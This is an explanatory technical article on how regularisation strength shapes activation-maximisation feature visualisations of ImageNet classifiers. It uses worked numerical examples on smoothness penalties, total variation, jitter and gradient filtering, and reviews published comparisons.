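# How regularisation strength changes feature visualisations of image classifiers

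## What activation maximisation does and what regularisation strength means

Activation maximisation studies an image-processing neural network by building an image that makes one chosen part of the network respond strongly. People then inspect the image for clues to what that part detects. Without constraints, the procedure produces noise, so practitioners add a *regulariser*, which is a penalty, filter, random transformation or restriction that steers the image towards something more orderly. Regularisation strength is how strongly the regulariser does this. With the network and the chosen part held fixed, a weak setting tends to give fine, repeated, edge-like patterns, and a stronger one tends to give larger parts of objects and sometimes whole objects. It is not obvious from the pictures how much of that change comes from the network and how much from the regulariser.

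### From a classifier to a feature visualisation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes. Most research on feature visualisation uses classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "gorilla", "daisy" and "king crab". The network receives each image as a list of numbers. An image of 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 154,587 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, typically sets negative sums to zero, and passes the results on. AlexNet, a much-studied classifier from 2012, has 60 million weights. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

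A *unit* is the part of the network under study. It can be a class output, such as the score for "gorilla", or something further inside the network. A convolutional layer applies small sets of weights at every position in the image. Each set produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and each cell in the grid is a neuron. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, studied a close copy of AlexNet whose fifth layer has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid. Channel 151 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Researchers visualise units to make discoveries like this, because the training labels don't reveal what the inner units detect.

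A unit's *activation*, a(x), is the number it produces for an image x. The *gradient* of a(x) is a list with one entry for each pixel value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel value increases. Software computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network.

Activation maximisation follows the gradient uphill. Start with random pixel values. Compute the gradient, add a small multiple of it to the image, and every pixel moves a little in the direction that raises the activation. Then do it again, because the gradient is different at the new image, and stop after a set number of steps or once the activation passes some threshold. In symbols, each step is

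x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

where ε is the step size. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out how closely this resembles training. Training changes the weights; activation maximisation freezes the weights and changes the image. The image at the end is the feature visualisation.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced and named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They searched over all possible images of a fixed norm (roughly, a fixed total contrast) for one that activated a unit most, rescaling the image after every step. Selecting existing images that strongly activated the unit would have left open how many to pick and what they had in common. Their networks were small, and most had learned without labels to model 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12 patches of photographs,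 rather than to classify images. Searches from nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them. On 20-by-20 patches the results were no longer consistent, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were simple.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried it over to an ImageNet classifier. Their objective has the form that matters from here on: find the image x that maximises

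a(x) − λR(x)

Here λ is the regularisation strength, and R(x) is a number that grows as the image gets worse by some standard. They used the sum of squared pixel values for R(x). For a(x) they used the raw class score rather than the probability, because the probability of "dog" also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

λ sets how much a change to the image must raise the activation to offset a given increase in the penalty. Suppose a change raises the activation by 2 and the penalty by 5. At λ = 0.1 the weighted penalty rises by only 0.5, so the change improves the objective, but at λ = 1 it rises by 5, which outweighs the gain in activation. Raising λ therefore tends to remove patterns that add little activation relative to their penalty. Which patterns those are depends on R as much as on the unit.

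### With no regulariser the result is noise

At λ = 0 only the activation counts. The result is high-frequency static, meaning that brightness and colour flip every few pixels, rather than a clean picture of the simplest thing the unit detects, such as a crisp edge. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows a run for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only static.

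The static is also a successful result of the optimisation, because at λ = 0 the only criterion is how strongly the network responds, and by that criterion the static beats most photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) quickly reached class probabilities above 99.99% with unrecognisable images. An ImageNet network's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 real validation photographs, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

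According to Yosinski and colleagues, such images contain extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no global structure. Bits of edge and texture are therefore present but hard to see. The images are closely related to *adversarial examples*, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classification. The main difference is that the ascent for an adversarial example starts from a photograph instead of random pixels. Starting from a photograph of a school bus, it can produce a barely altered bus that the network classifies as "ostrich".

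Nobody has fully explained why the noise is so fine-grained. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. They measured an average activation of 90 for first-layer filters that detect coarse edges, and only 5.4 for those that detect the finest edges. If the next layer compensates with larger weights on the fine filters, those weights amplify fine patterns most when the gradient passes back through them. The problem persists in newer architectures. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, worked with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (a network that handles an image as a sequence of patches), and still treat plain pixel-by-pixel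 optimisation as a source of noise.

### Strength has no common unit

λ is only one of the settings that act as regularisation strength. Many regularisers never appear as a penalty in a formula; the program simply does something to the image between steps. The strength is then the width of a blur, or how often the blur happens, or the number of pixels by which the image jumps about.

The published values of regularisation strength are hard to compare. Yosinski and colleagues made most of their pictures with a setting that shrinks all pixel values by 0.01% at each step and applies a blur of width 1 every fourth step. Another of their settings doesn't blur the image, but shrinks pixel values by 30% per step and sets the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. Neither setting can be called stronger without first defining strength. Olah and colleagues randomly shift the image by up to 16 pixels,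 rotate it by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5%, then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) uses 100 rounds of smoothing for every step that raises the activation.

Even the strength of a given λ depends on the penalty and the scale of the network's activations. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) sets λ to 10 throughout, which can be interpreted only for that study's penalty and network. Doubling every activation of a unit would make the same λ half as strong relative to the activation, without changing what the unit responds to.

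The oddest form of regularisation restricts the search to the output of a generator, a second network that has learned to turn short codes into realistic pictures. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* introduced this approach in 2016. The search runs over codes instead of pixels, so it can't reach an image that the generator can't produce. This is equivalent to giving such images an infinite penalty, and it leaves no strength to adjust. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, similarly treats regularisation in general as, in effect, a choice of search space.

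Some regularisation strengths can be converted into one another. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat blurring the image after every step as equivalent to adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, so a blur width corresponds to some value of λ. This match depends on blurring the image itself. If the program blurs only the gradient, each step's contribution is blurred once instead of again at every later step, and the result is less smooth. Step size matters too. In their 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found that lowering it made the regularisation much stronger, even though the shrinkage per step stayed the same and the blur hardly changed, because each step now did less to raise the activation while the regulariser's effect was not reduced to match. Many classes then never reached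 99% confidence, though some of the pictures became clearer.

"Stronger" has a clear meaning within a *sweep*, a series of visualisations of one unit in which only the regularisation strength changes. Ranking different kinds of regularisation by strength, such as a 16-pixel jitter against a blur of width 1, is a judgement call.

### The Distill spectrum

The best-known judgement of this kind is a diagram that Olah and colleagues published in the online journal Distill. It arranges the whole field on one line, from weak to strong:

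1. no regularisation, which gives adversarial noise;
2. frequency penalisation, which discourages fine detail, for instance by blurring;
3. transformation robustness, which shifts, scales or rotates the image at random at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes grow;
4. learned priors, which are models of what real images look like, generators among them;
5. dataset examples, where nobody synthesises anything and one just looks up the real images that excite the unit most.

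In the diagram, weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but has less connection to how the network is used, while strong regularisation produces realistic pictures that can include those correlations. For example, at the strongly regularised end, a photograph of a bird on a branch might excite a unit because of the bird or because of the branch, and we can't tell which from the photograph alone. Learned priors have some of the same problem. Olah and colleagues concede that with a strong prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

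This line is very useful for seeing the options but less useful as a measure of strength, because it ranks families of methods rather than amounts of regularisation. A heavy blur surely constrains an image more than a one-pixel jitter does, yet blurring sits to the left of jitter on the line. Researchers also combine families, and most of the pictures in the Distill article come from a mixture.

### Layer depth is a different sequence

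The more famous progression from edges to objects comes from changing the layer while the regulariser stays fixed, and it is easy to confuse with the effect of changing regularisation strength. In a recent example, Zhu and Cangelosi ran the same procedure for 1,000 steps on every unit of a small network called MobileNet. Early layers gave edges, gradients and fine textures. Middle layers gave honeycombs, grids and spirals, and late ones gave fur, eyes and shapes like flowers or faces.

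Yosinski and colleagues vary the layer and the regularisation strength separately in one paper. One figure shows visualisations from eight layers under a single regularisation setting, progressing from edges and corners to wheels, faces and bottles. Another shows the effect of increasing each of four regularisers on its own, from none to strong.

A figure that compares layers and one that sweeps regularisation strength can both run from small, simple images to large, complex ones, but they support nearly opposite inferences. The layer comparison uses the same visualisation settings throughout, so differences between its images must originate in the units, though those settings may constrain some layers more than others. The sweep shows one unit with fixed weights, so differences between its images come from the change in regularisation. A sweep may still reveal several things the unit responds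 to, but it can't show that the unit "builds up" from edges to objects, because the network doesn't change as λ rises.

The first layer provides a useful check on this, because each unit's activation there is a weighted sum of pixels. Erhan and colleagues note that the image of a given norm that most activates such a unit is the unit's own filter, up to a scale factor. An edge in that image is therefore part of the filter. Stronger regularisation could not reveal a dog there, since the filter covers only a small patch of the image. The edge-like scraps in a weakly regularised picture of the "gorilla" output need some other explanation.

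### Faithful, realistic, recognisable

A visualisation is *faithful* if it correctly indicates how the unit behaves on natural images. If the picture shows dog heads, photographs of dog heads should excite the unit, and photographs without them generally shouldn't. Faithfulness is separate from whether the picture is *realistic* (looks like a photograph) or *recognisable* (a viewer can name what is in it).

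These qualities do not always occur together in practice. The bell-pepper static does excite its unit, but we can learn little from it about how the unit responds to photographs. The bird on its branch is as realistic as an image can be, but it may still mislead. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that a faithful picture may also be unrecognisable if the network has learned a pattern that people have no name for.

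Olah and colleagues describe a milder failure in a unit of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. A single visualisation showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which a viewer would naturally take for the top of a dog's head. When they generated a set of deliberately varied visualisations, some had no eyes. The real images that activated the unit included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, so "top of a dog's head" was too narrow a description.

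Choosing a regulariser by eye favours recognisable pictures. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) therefore calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation", because some of the interpreting happens before anyone looks at the result. Yosinski and colleagues wanted pictures that people could interpret, and chose their four preferred settings by reviewing images generated with 300 random combinations.

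## Why regularisation favours some spatial scales over others

Visualisations shift from fine fragments to large shapes in a sweep because λ sets the balance between the activation and the penalty. Small worked examples with made-up numbers show how this happens.

### A smoothness penalty acting on waves

Any image is a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes. A wave of frequency k has k light-and-dark cycles across the image, so k = 1 gives broad stripes and k = 10 gives fairly thin ones. Its amplitude, or contrast, is c(k). Increasing c(k) by a small amount raises the activation by roughly g(k) times that amount. The values g(k) are the gradient, listed by frequency instead of by pixel.

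Now penalise roughness, using the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a wave this grows as k²c(k)², because twice as many stripes means that brightness changes twice as fast, and squaring turns the 2 into a 4. A linear activation has no maximum, since more contrast always gives more activation. The example therefore also needs a mild penalty on contrast itself, ½c(k)², which stays in place at every λ. The quantity to maximise is

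Σₖ [ g(k)c(k) − ½c(k)² − ½λk²c(k)² ]

Each wave has its own term, so its best amplitude doesn't depend on the other waves. Setting the derivative of the term to zero gives

c(k) = g(k) / (1 + λk²)

Suppose the unit is five times as sensitive to the fine wave as to the coarse one, with g = 1 at k = 1 and g = 5 at k = 10. At λ = 0 the fine wave has five times the contrast of the coarse one. At λ = 0.1 the amplitudes are 0.45 (fine) and 0.91 (coarse), a fine-to-coarse ratio of 0.5. At λ = 1 the ratio is 0.1. The two waves are equally strong at about λ = 0.04, and the ratio falls smoothly through that point. It levels off at 0.05 as λ grows, so the fine wave never vanishes relative to the coarse one.

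The unit is five times as sensitive to the stripes as to the broad band, and g is the same throughout. But in order, the pictures show stripes, then a broad band with faint stripes on it, then almost only the band. A viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the unit mainly detects broad bands.

Real gradients do seem to be larger at fine scales. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studied the gradients behind attribution maps, which mark the pixels of a given image that most affect a classifier's decision. In ResNet50, a convolutional ImageNet network, the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling made a clear difference. Part of the large g at fine scales therefore comes from the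 architecture rather than from training, so a penalty that suppresses it isn't necessarily hiding something the network learned.

Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that the filtered gradient predicted the effect of changing the image almost as well as the original. This may not hold for activation maximisation, which moves the image along the gradient itself, including its fine stripes, and so can build up patterns that other changes to an image rarely contain.

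### Total variation depends on the length of edges

The quadratic penalty in the wave example has a close relative in total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a family of penalties that contains both. Take the horizontal difference h and the vertical difference v at each pixel, and add up

(h² + v²)^(β/2)

over the whole image. The exponent β = 2 gives the quadratic penalty, and β = 1 gives total variation.

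The exponent matters most at edges. A step in brightness from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to either penalty. If the same change is spread over ten pixels, total variation still adds 10 × 0.1 = 1, but the quadratic penalty adds only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Quadratic smoothing therefore favours soft ramps over sharp edges. Total variation penalises both equally and limits the total amount of edge. For a flat bright shape on a dark background, it equals the length of the outline times the contrast.

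A 64×64 square covers 4,096 pixels, as do sixty-four separate 8×8 squares of the same brightness. The small squares have eight times as much edge in total, 2,048 pixels compared with 256. If the two patterns excite the unit equally, the large square has a higher regularised objective at every λ above zero. At λ = 0.01, the small squares would need to produce about 18 more units of activation to match it.

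Research on cleaning up noisy photographs turns out to apply here directly. With the fixed contrast penalty from the wave example, and writing g now for the gradient as an image, the linear problem rearranges by completing the square:

g·x − ½‖x‖² = ½‖g‖² − ½‖x − g‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on x, so maximising a linear activation under a total variation penalty is the same as denoising the gradient as if it were a noisy photograph. According to *Scale recognition, regularization parameter selection, and Meyer's G norm*, by Strong, Aujol and Chan, this kind of denoising lowers a flat feature's contrast by λ divided by the feature's "scale", which is its area divided by its perimeter. The large square has scale 16 and each small square has scale 2. If both kinds start with contrast 1, then at λ = 2 the small squares disappear and the large one keeps seven eighths of its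 contrast.

The rule is exact only for radially symmetric features such as discs. Squares lose a little more at their corners. Under the rule, a line has the same scale as a square twice as wide, however long the line is, so total variation doesn't simply select for size. A whisker or a wire disappears early even if it crosses the whole picture.

Total variation favours large patches only where the activation grows with the area covered. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image from the output of a network layer, true total variation produced isolated bright spikes. If the network samples the image at scattered points, a tiny spike gives a high value at one of them with the least penalty, because its outline is short. Raising β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the image blurrier, and they used β = 2 as their default. They note that the "TV norm" in their earlier paper was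 the quadratic penalty at β = 2, so the name a paper uses is not a reliable guide to which of the two penalties produced its pictures.

### How a picture can switch suddenly

In the wave and square examples the fine patterns fade gradually, but a sweep can also jump. Suppose the search has three candidate images:

- a detailed one with activation 10 and penalty 4
- a smoother one with activation 7 and penalty 1
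- a blank one with activation 0 and penalty 0

The detailed, smoother and blank images score 10 − 4λ, 7 − λ and 0 respectively. The detailed image scores highest until λ = 1, the smoother one from there to λ = 7, and the blank one after that. At λ = 0.99 the detailed image scores 6.04 and the smoother one 6.01. At λ = 1.01 they score 5.96 and 5.99. This small change in λ barely changes the scores, but it makes a completely different image the highest-scoring one for the same network.

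A fourth candidate with activation 8 and penalty 3 would excite the unit more than the smoother image does, but it would not be the best candidate at any λ, because it beats the smoother image only below λ = 0.5 and the detailed one only above λ = 2. A sweep can therefore miss images that excite the unit strongly, however finely the values of λ are spaced.

Both behaviours are proven in image denoising, where Chan and Esedoḡlu (2004), in *Aspects of Total Variation Regularized L1 Function Approximation*, worked out what total variation regularisation does to a white disc. If the program measures closeness to the original by squared differences, the disc fades steadily as regularisation gets stronger. If it uses absolute differences, the disc keeps its full contrast until regularisation passes a threshold proportional to the disc's radius, then disappears all at once. The disc and the regulariser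 are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the program measures closeness.

For a real unit, the objective usually has many separate peaks. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran activation maximisation from four random starting images, and for one unit they got what looked like four variants of a vehicle's wheel. As λ changes, each peak can shift, which changes the visualisation gradually, or a different peak can become the highest, which makes it jump. A sudden change from texture to animal face in a sweep of λ is therefore not evidence that the network has a texture stage and a face stage.

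### Activation never rises with strength, at exact maximisers

In the example with three candidates, the winner's activation went from 10 to 7 to 0. It is possible to prove that it could not have gone up. Let x₁ be an image that maximises the objective at λ₁, and x₂ one that does so at a larger value λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own λ:

a(x₁) − λ₁R(x₁) ≥ a(x₂) − λ₁R(x₂)

a(x₂) − λ₂R(x₂) ≥ a(x₁) − λ₂R(x₁)

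Add the two lines. The activations cancel, leaving

(λ₂ − λ₁)(R(x₁) − R(x₂)) ≥ 0

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, R(x₁) must be at least R(x₂), so the penalty never rises with strength. Rearranging the first inequality then gives

a(x₁) − a(x₂) ≥ λ₁(R(x₁) − R(x₂)) ≥ 0

so the activation never rises either. Chan and Esedoḡlu use the same exchange argument for denoising.

The proof holds for any function a and any penalty R, including a randomly wired network and a penalty on the colour blue, so a fall in activation as regularisation strength increases is not evidence about the unit.

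An exact maximiser does tell us something about other images. If x* is the maximiser at some λ, then every image x satisfies

a(x) ≤ a(x*) + λ(R(x) − R(x*))

In the three-candidate example, the smoother image, with activation 7 and penalty 1, wins at λ = 2. Any image with penalty 4 can therefore have an activation of at most 7 + 2 × (4 − 1) = 13, and the detailed image's activation of 10 is within this limit. Solving at more values of λ gives more upper bounds, and the activation cannot exceed the lowest of them. At λ = 1, the bound for an image with penalty 4 is exactly 10, the detailed image's activation.

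These are all upper bounds on activation. If a strongly regularised picture shows a dog's head, the inequality limits how strongly a photograph of a dog could activate the unit, but the photograph might not activate it at all. Even a sweep solved exactly at every λ would therefore leave open whether the pictures are faithful. Formal impossibility theorems also limit what visualisations can predict.

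In practice, gradient ascent may not find the exact maximiser, because it climbs to a local maximum near its starting point. Suppose that at λ = 0.5 it settles on the smoother image, which scores 6.5, and misses the detailed image, which scores 8. If a different starting point leads it to the detailed image at λ = 0.9, the recorded activation rises from 7 to 10 as regularisation gets stronger. The ceiling also fails, because the smoother image at λ = 0.5 gives a ceiling of 8.5 for images with penalty 4, and the detailed image reaches 10.

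Many runs stop before reaching even the nearest local maximum. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for each image and reports that results kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially. The theorem provides an easy check on a sweep. If the activation rises anywhere as λ increases, at least one run has missed its exact optimum. The check works only where λ multiplies a fixed penalty. With jitter, for instance, the activation of the unshifted image at the exact optimum can't be higher than it would be without jitter, but it could rise or fall between two non-zero jitter ranges.

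### Filtering the image and filtering the gradient

For programs that apply a filter instead of an explicit λ, Baust and colleagues give a single update rule. Written for ascent, with g for the gradient at the current image and ∗ for applying a filter, it is

x ← K₁ ∗ (x + ε K₂ ∗ g)

K₂ filters the gradient before the step, and K₁ filters the whole image after it. The rule comes from medical image registration, the task of warping one scan to match another. In that field, filtering the accumulated result is called "elastic" and filtering only the update is called "fluid".

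Filtering the image works like a penalty, and wave amplitudes show how closely. A narrow blur of width σ multiplies the amplitude of wave k by about 1 − ½σ²k². A gradient step on the smoothness penalty multiplies it by 1 − ελk². The two match when

λ = σ² / 2ε

The effective λ is inversely proportional to step size, so halving the step while keeping the same blur doubles it. This helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues got much stronger regularisation in 2014 just by taking smaller steps. A narrow blur closely matches a k² penalty, but a wide Gaussian blur suppresses very fine waves far more heavily than the penalty does.

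Applying n blurs of width σ has the same effect as applying one blur of width √n·σ, because the squares of the widths add. A hundred blurs of width 1 are therefore equivalent to one blur of width 10. Baust and colleagues give the combined width as nσ, which is too large, but their argument still holds because updates from early steps are still blurred far more than those from late ones.

Filtering only the gradient is preconditioning, which changes the route and speed of the ascent but not the objective or its peaks. The ascent stops where the filtered gradient is zero. If the filter weakens some spatial frequencies without completely removing any, the filtered gradient is zero only where the original gradient is also zero.

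Instead of a Gaussian, Baust and colleagues propose a filter that follows from a change in how one measures distance between images. "Steepest ascent" means the most activation gained per unit of distance moved, so the steepest direction depends on the ruler. The ordinary ruler adds up squared pixel changes. A Sobolev ruler adds γ times the squared differences between neighbouring changes, which makes a step in a fine pattern count as longer. Under this ruler the steepest direction is the ordinary gradient after the filter

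(Id − γΔ)⁻¹

where Id leaves an image unchanged and Δ, the Laplacian, measures how far each pixel differs from its neighbours. In terms of waves, the filter multiplies g(k) by 1/(1 + γk²). That is the formula from the smoothness penalty, with γ in place of λ. It falls off more slowly than a Gaussian at high frequencies, so more of each sharp edge gets through.

With the penalty, the formula describes where the ascent ends up, but with preconditioning the same formula describes only the direction of each step. The table tracks the ratio of fine to coarse contrast for the two waves from earlier. Both runs start from a blank image and use a step size of 0.1 and the fixed contrast penalty.

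| Steps taken | Smoothness penalty, λ = 0.1 | Sobolev-filtered gradient, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The run with the penalty starts with stripes and loses them, while the run with the filtered gradient starts with a broad band and slowly develops stripes as strong as those produced without a filter. If both runs were stopped after ten steps, the methods would appear equivalent.

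*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also regularises. Its runs did not seem to have converged, which fits the view that preconditioning only speeds up the ascent. However, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns with every other regulariser switched off, which fits the view that it also regularises. Both observations are compatible in the simple case shown in the table, where a run that stops early has fewer fine patterns even though the optimum contains all of them. The number of steps is therefore itself a regularisation strength in that case. In a real network, preconditioning can also change the route of the ascent so that it reaches a different peak.

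Baust and colleagues divide regularisation methods into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit methods add a penalty, as total variation and image blurring do. Implicit methods change the space of images or the measure of distance in it, as Sobolev gradients and generator networks do. Jitter is the only method they leave unclassified.

They also tested three methods on a related task, reconstructing 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, from a layer of one network and using a different network to classify the results. For reconstructions from VGG19, the second network classified 44.0% correctly with total variation, 43.5% with gradient filtering and 13.8% with filtering of both the gradient and the image. For reconstructions from the deeper DenseNet121, the figures were 5.9%, 4.5% and 10.4%. Total variation and gradient filtering thus gave similar results despite their different mathematics,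 and filtering the image as well helped or hurt depending on the network and layer. In activation maximisation, including their pictures of the king crab class, filtering only the gradient gave mostly fine detail, while filtering the image gave both coarse and fine detail.

### How jitter cancels fine patterns

With jitter, the program computes each gradient at a randomly shifted position. Mahendran and Vedaldi write the objective as the average activation over all allowed shifts. The program draws one shift per step instead of computing this average, and the effects average out over many steps.

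The network's grid of sampling points can add a checkerboard to the gradient, with brightness that flips at every pixel. Shifting the image by one pixel makes the gradient push each pixel in the opposite direction. If even and odd shifts are equally likely, the pushes cancel and the checkerboard doesn't grow. A one-pixel shift barely changes a wave that is 64 pixels long. Averaging over sixteen equally likely shifts, from 0 to 15 pixels, removes grid-bound stripes with a period of 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, but leaves the 64-pixel wave with 90% of its strength.

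Jitter acts as a blur on patterns bound to the grid, but not on patterns that a unit detects anywhere in the image. If a unit responds to fur regardless of its position, shifting the image doesn't change the activation. The gradient shifts with the image, so successive updates reinforce one another and fine fur can grow as well as a large shape can. Jitter therefore removes fine patterns only when their exact position matters, a distinction no blur can make. This is probably why Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter made the structures in AlexNet's "tree frog" visualisation both larger and crisper, whereas a blur would be expected to make them larger and softer.

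*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation in attribution maps for vision transformers. It applies small random shifts and rotations to the input, computes a map for each version, undoes the movement and averages the results. This largely removes grid-like artefacts from the image patches and attention layers, because they stay in place while the image moves. Unlike feature visualisation, the method explains decisions about existing photographs and does not synthesise images.

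*DAVE* also averages over small amounts of random noise. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) includes a theorem in which such averaging acts as a low-pass filter and the gradient as a high-pass one. "Frequency" there appears to mean how rapidly the network's output varies as the whole image changes, not how fine the stripes or other patterns within the image are.

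### Why smoothness alone doesn't produce an object

All of these mechanisms can make patterns larger, but a larger pattern need not be a coherent object. Suppose an image has four smooth patches on a plain background that look like two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Moving the patches changes neither total variation nor the quadratic penalty, as long as they don't touch one another or the border, because every outline keeps its length and every pixel difference keeps its size. A face and a scrambled face therefore have the same penalties, so if the patches end up in the right places, the arrangement must come from the activation, the starting image or luck.

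The same reasoning can help identify where other features of a picture come from. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in some of their reconstructions from deep layers. Their penalty treats all colour channels alike, so they concluded that the green probably came from the network.

The activation often does little to determine how the parts of an image are arranged. Some reconstructions of photographs from a late layer of VGG-VD-16, a deep convolutional network, contained several copies of the animal or its parts at different positions and sizes. The network's representation of these images was very similar to that of the original. In the same study, visualisations of class outputs showed recognisable pieces of a goose or a tree frog, but fragmented and scrambled. If a unit responds about as well to scattered parts as to a whole animal, and the penalty is equal for both, then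 a(x) − λR(x) doesn't favour the whole animal, and raising λ doesn't help.

If λ is large enough, a smoothness penalty outweighs everything else and the search produces uniform grey, the smoothest possible image. To favour one whole animal, R has to depend on how parts usually fit together. One choice is R(x) = −log p(x), where p is a probability distribution over natural images. The search then maximises p(x)·exp(a(x)/λ). A well-formed animal can score higher than the scattered parts, even if the unit responds no more to it, because such animals are common in photographs.

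## Image comparisons with hand-designed regularisers

If smoothness penalties and jitter can enlarge patterns but can't arrange them into an object, stronger regularisation should replace noise with larger patterns in pictures of the same unit, but not necessarily produce a whole object. The published comparisons mostly fit this prediction, but they cover only a handful of units, and researchers judged nearly all the comparisons by eye.

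### Four regularisers, increased one at a time

The clearest sweeps come from Yosinski and colleagues, who used a network closely modelled on AlexNet. Their figure has one row for each of four regularisers, and each row runs in equal increments from no regularisation to a strong setting. L2 decay shrinks every pixel value at each step, and a second regulariser blurs the image. Norm clipping sets the faintest pixels to zero, and contribution clipping does the same to the pixels that matter least to the activation. The program estimates how much a pixel matters by multiplying its values by their gradients, summing over the three colour channels and taking the absolute value. Yosinski and colleagues introduced clipping because nearly every pixel has some gradient, so the background otherwise fills with patterns that each raise the activation slightly.

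Each regulariser on its own makes the images somewhat easier to interpret than the unregularised noise. At the highest strengths, however, L2 decay makes the optimisation fail, and both kinds of clipping make the images harder to interpret. The researchers mention no such failure for blur, although a wide enough blur would leave uniform grey. The caption doesn't identify the unit or give any activations, so readers can't tell whether a failed image no longer activates the unit or only looks empty to a person.

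Combinations worked better than any single regulariser, which is why the researchers ran their random search over 300 settings. The four they kept give very different pictures of the same "gorilla" output:

| Shrinkage per step | Blur | Pixels set to zero | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | width 0.5, every fourth step | faintest 50% | a sparse set of important regions |
| 30% | none | faintest 20% | high-frequency patterns |
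| 0.01% | width 1, every fourth step | none | lower-frequency patterns |
| none | width 0.5, every fourth step | 90% that contribute least | at most a tenth of the pixels filled in |

Stronger regularisation does not always produce larger patterns. A setting of 30% shrinkage per step is thousands of times stronger than one of 0.01%, yet its patterns are finer. Ten steps after the program adds a gradient to the image, less than 3% of it remains at 30% shrinkage, compared with about 99.9% at 0.01%. The heavily shrunk image is therefore little more than the last few gradients, which are fine-grained to begin with. L2 decay penalises contrast equally at every scale, so raising it does not favour large shapes. For patterns to grow with regularisation strength, the regulariser has to penalise fine detail in particular.

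### Filtering the image or only the gradient

Baust and colleagues applied a smoothing filter to the gradient, to the image or to both, using either a Gaussian filter or their own Sobolev filter. They visualised the "king crab" output of VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with 160 steps of size 5 and a filter 11 pixels across. They used only two pixels of jitter so that other regularisers would interfere as little as possible.

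Coarse detail appeared alongside fine detail only when the researchers filtered the image, whether or not they also filtered the gradient. The Sobolev filter gave crisper results than the Gaussian. In the pictures with coarse detail, the researchers also saw people in the background holding the crab, and they printed an ImageNet photograph of such a scene alongside.

Neither filter contains anything about people. If the shapes are people, they almost certainly come from the network, which would have learned that people and king crabs tend to appear together. That would be a useful discovery about the classifier that the gradient-filtered pictures of the same output would not have revealed. But it is easier to see a person in a vague upright shape after looking at the photograph. Baust and colleagues didn't ask viewers who hadn't seen it, and they didn't check whether adding a person to a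 photograph of a crab raises the crab score.

For the "daisy" output of VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, filtering the image again gave a wider range of scales than filtering the gradient or penalising total variation. Adding jitter of up to 30% of the image's size and continuing the ascent at two larger image sizes brought no significant improvement, even though jitter counts as stronger regularisation than blurring on the Distill spectrum. The reason may be that repeated filtering had already regularised the image heavily.

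The daisy pictures are less useful for comparing the networks because Baust and colleagues used a step size of 5 for VGG19 and 60 for ResNet50, and step size affects how strongly a filter regularises. Their conclusion about filtering holds within each network, where the settings are closer.

### Blur, total variation and jitter

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* compares several methods side by side on class outputs of CaffeNet. The researchers used classes for which earlier papers had already published pictures, rather than choosing them by appearance.

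A small Gaussian blur made the images more recognisable but too soft, while total variation kept the edges. Adding jitter to total variation made no visible improvement. Blur combined with jitter did just as well as total variation when the blur radius was gradually reduced during the run. Regularisers with quite different mathematics can therefore produce images of about the same quality, at least on this network.

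Jitter did make a visible difference to the AlexNet "tree frog" in Mahendran and Vedaldi. They set the amount of jitter to a quarter of the spacing between a layer's sampling points. For a class output that spacing is 32 pixels, which gives shifts of 0 to 7 pixels. This may not conflict with the result in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, which uses true total variation, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's default quadratic penalty leaves soft edges for jitter to sharpen. Nobody seems to have settled the question by visualising the same unit under each penalty, with and without jitter.

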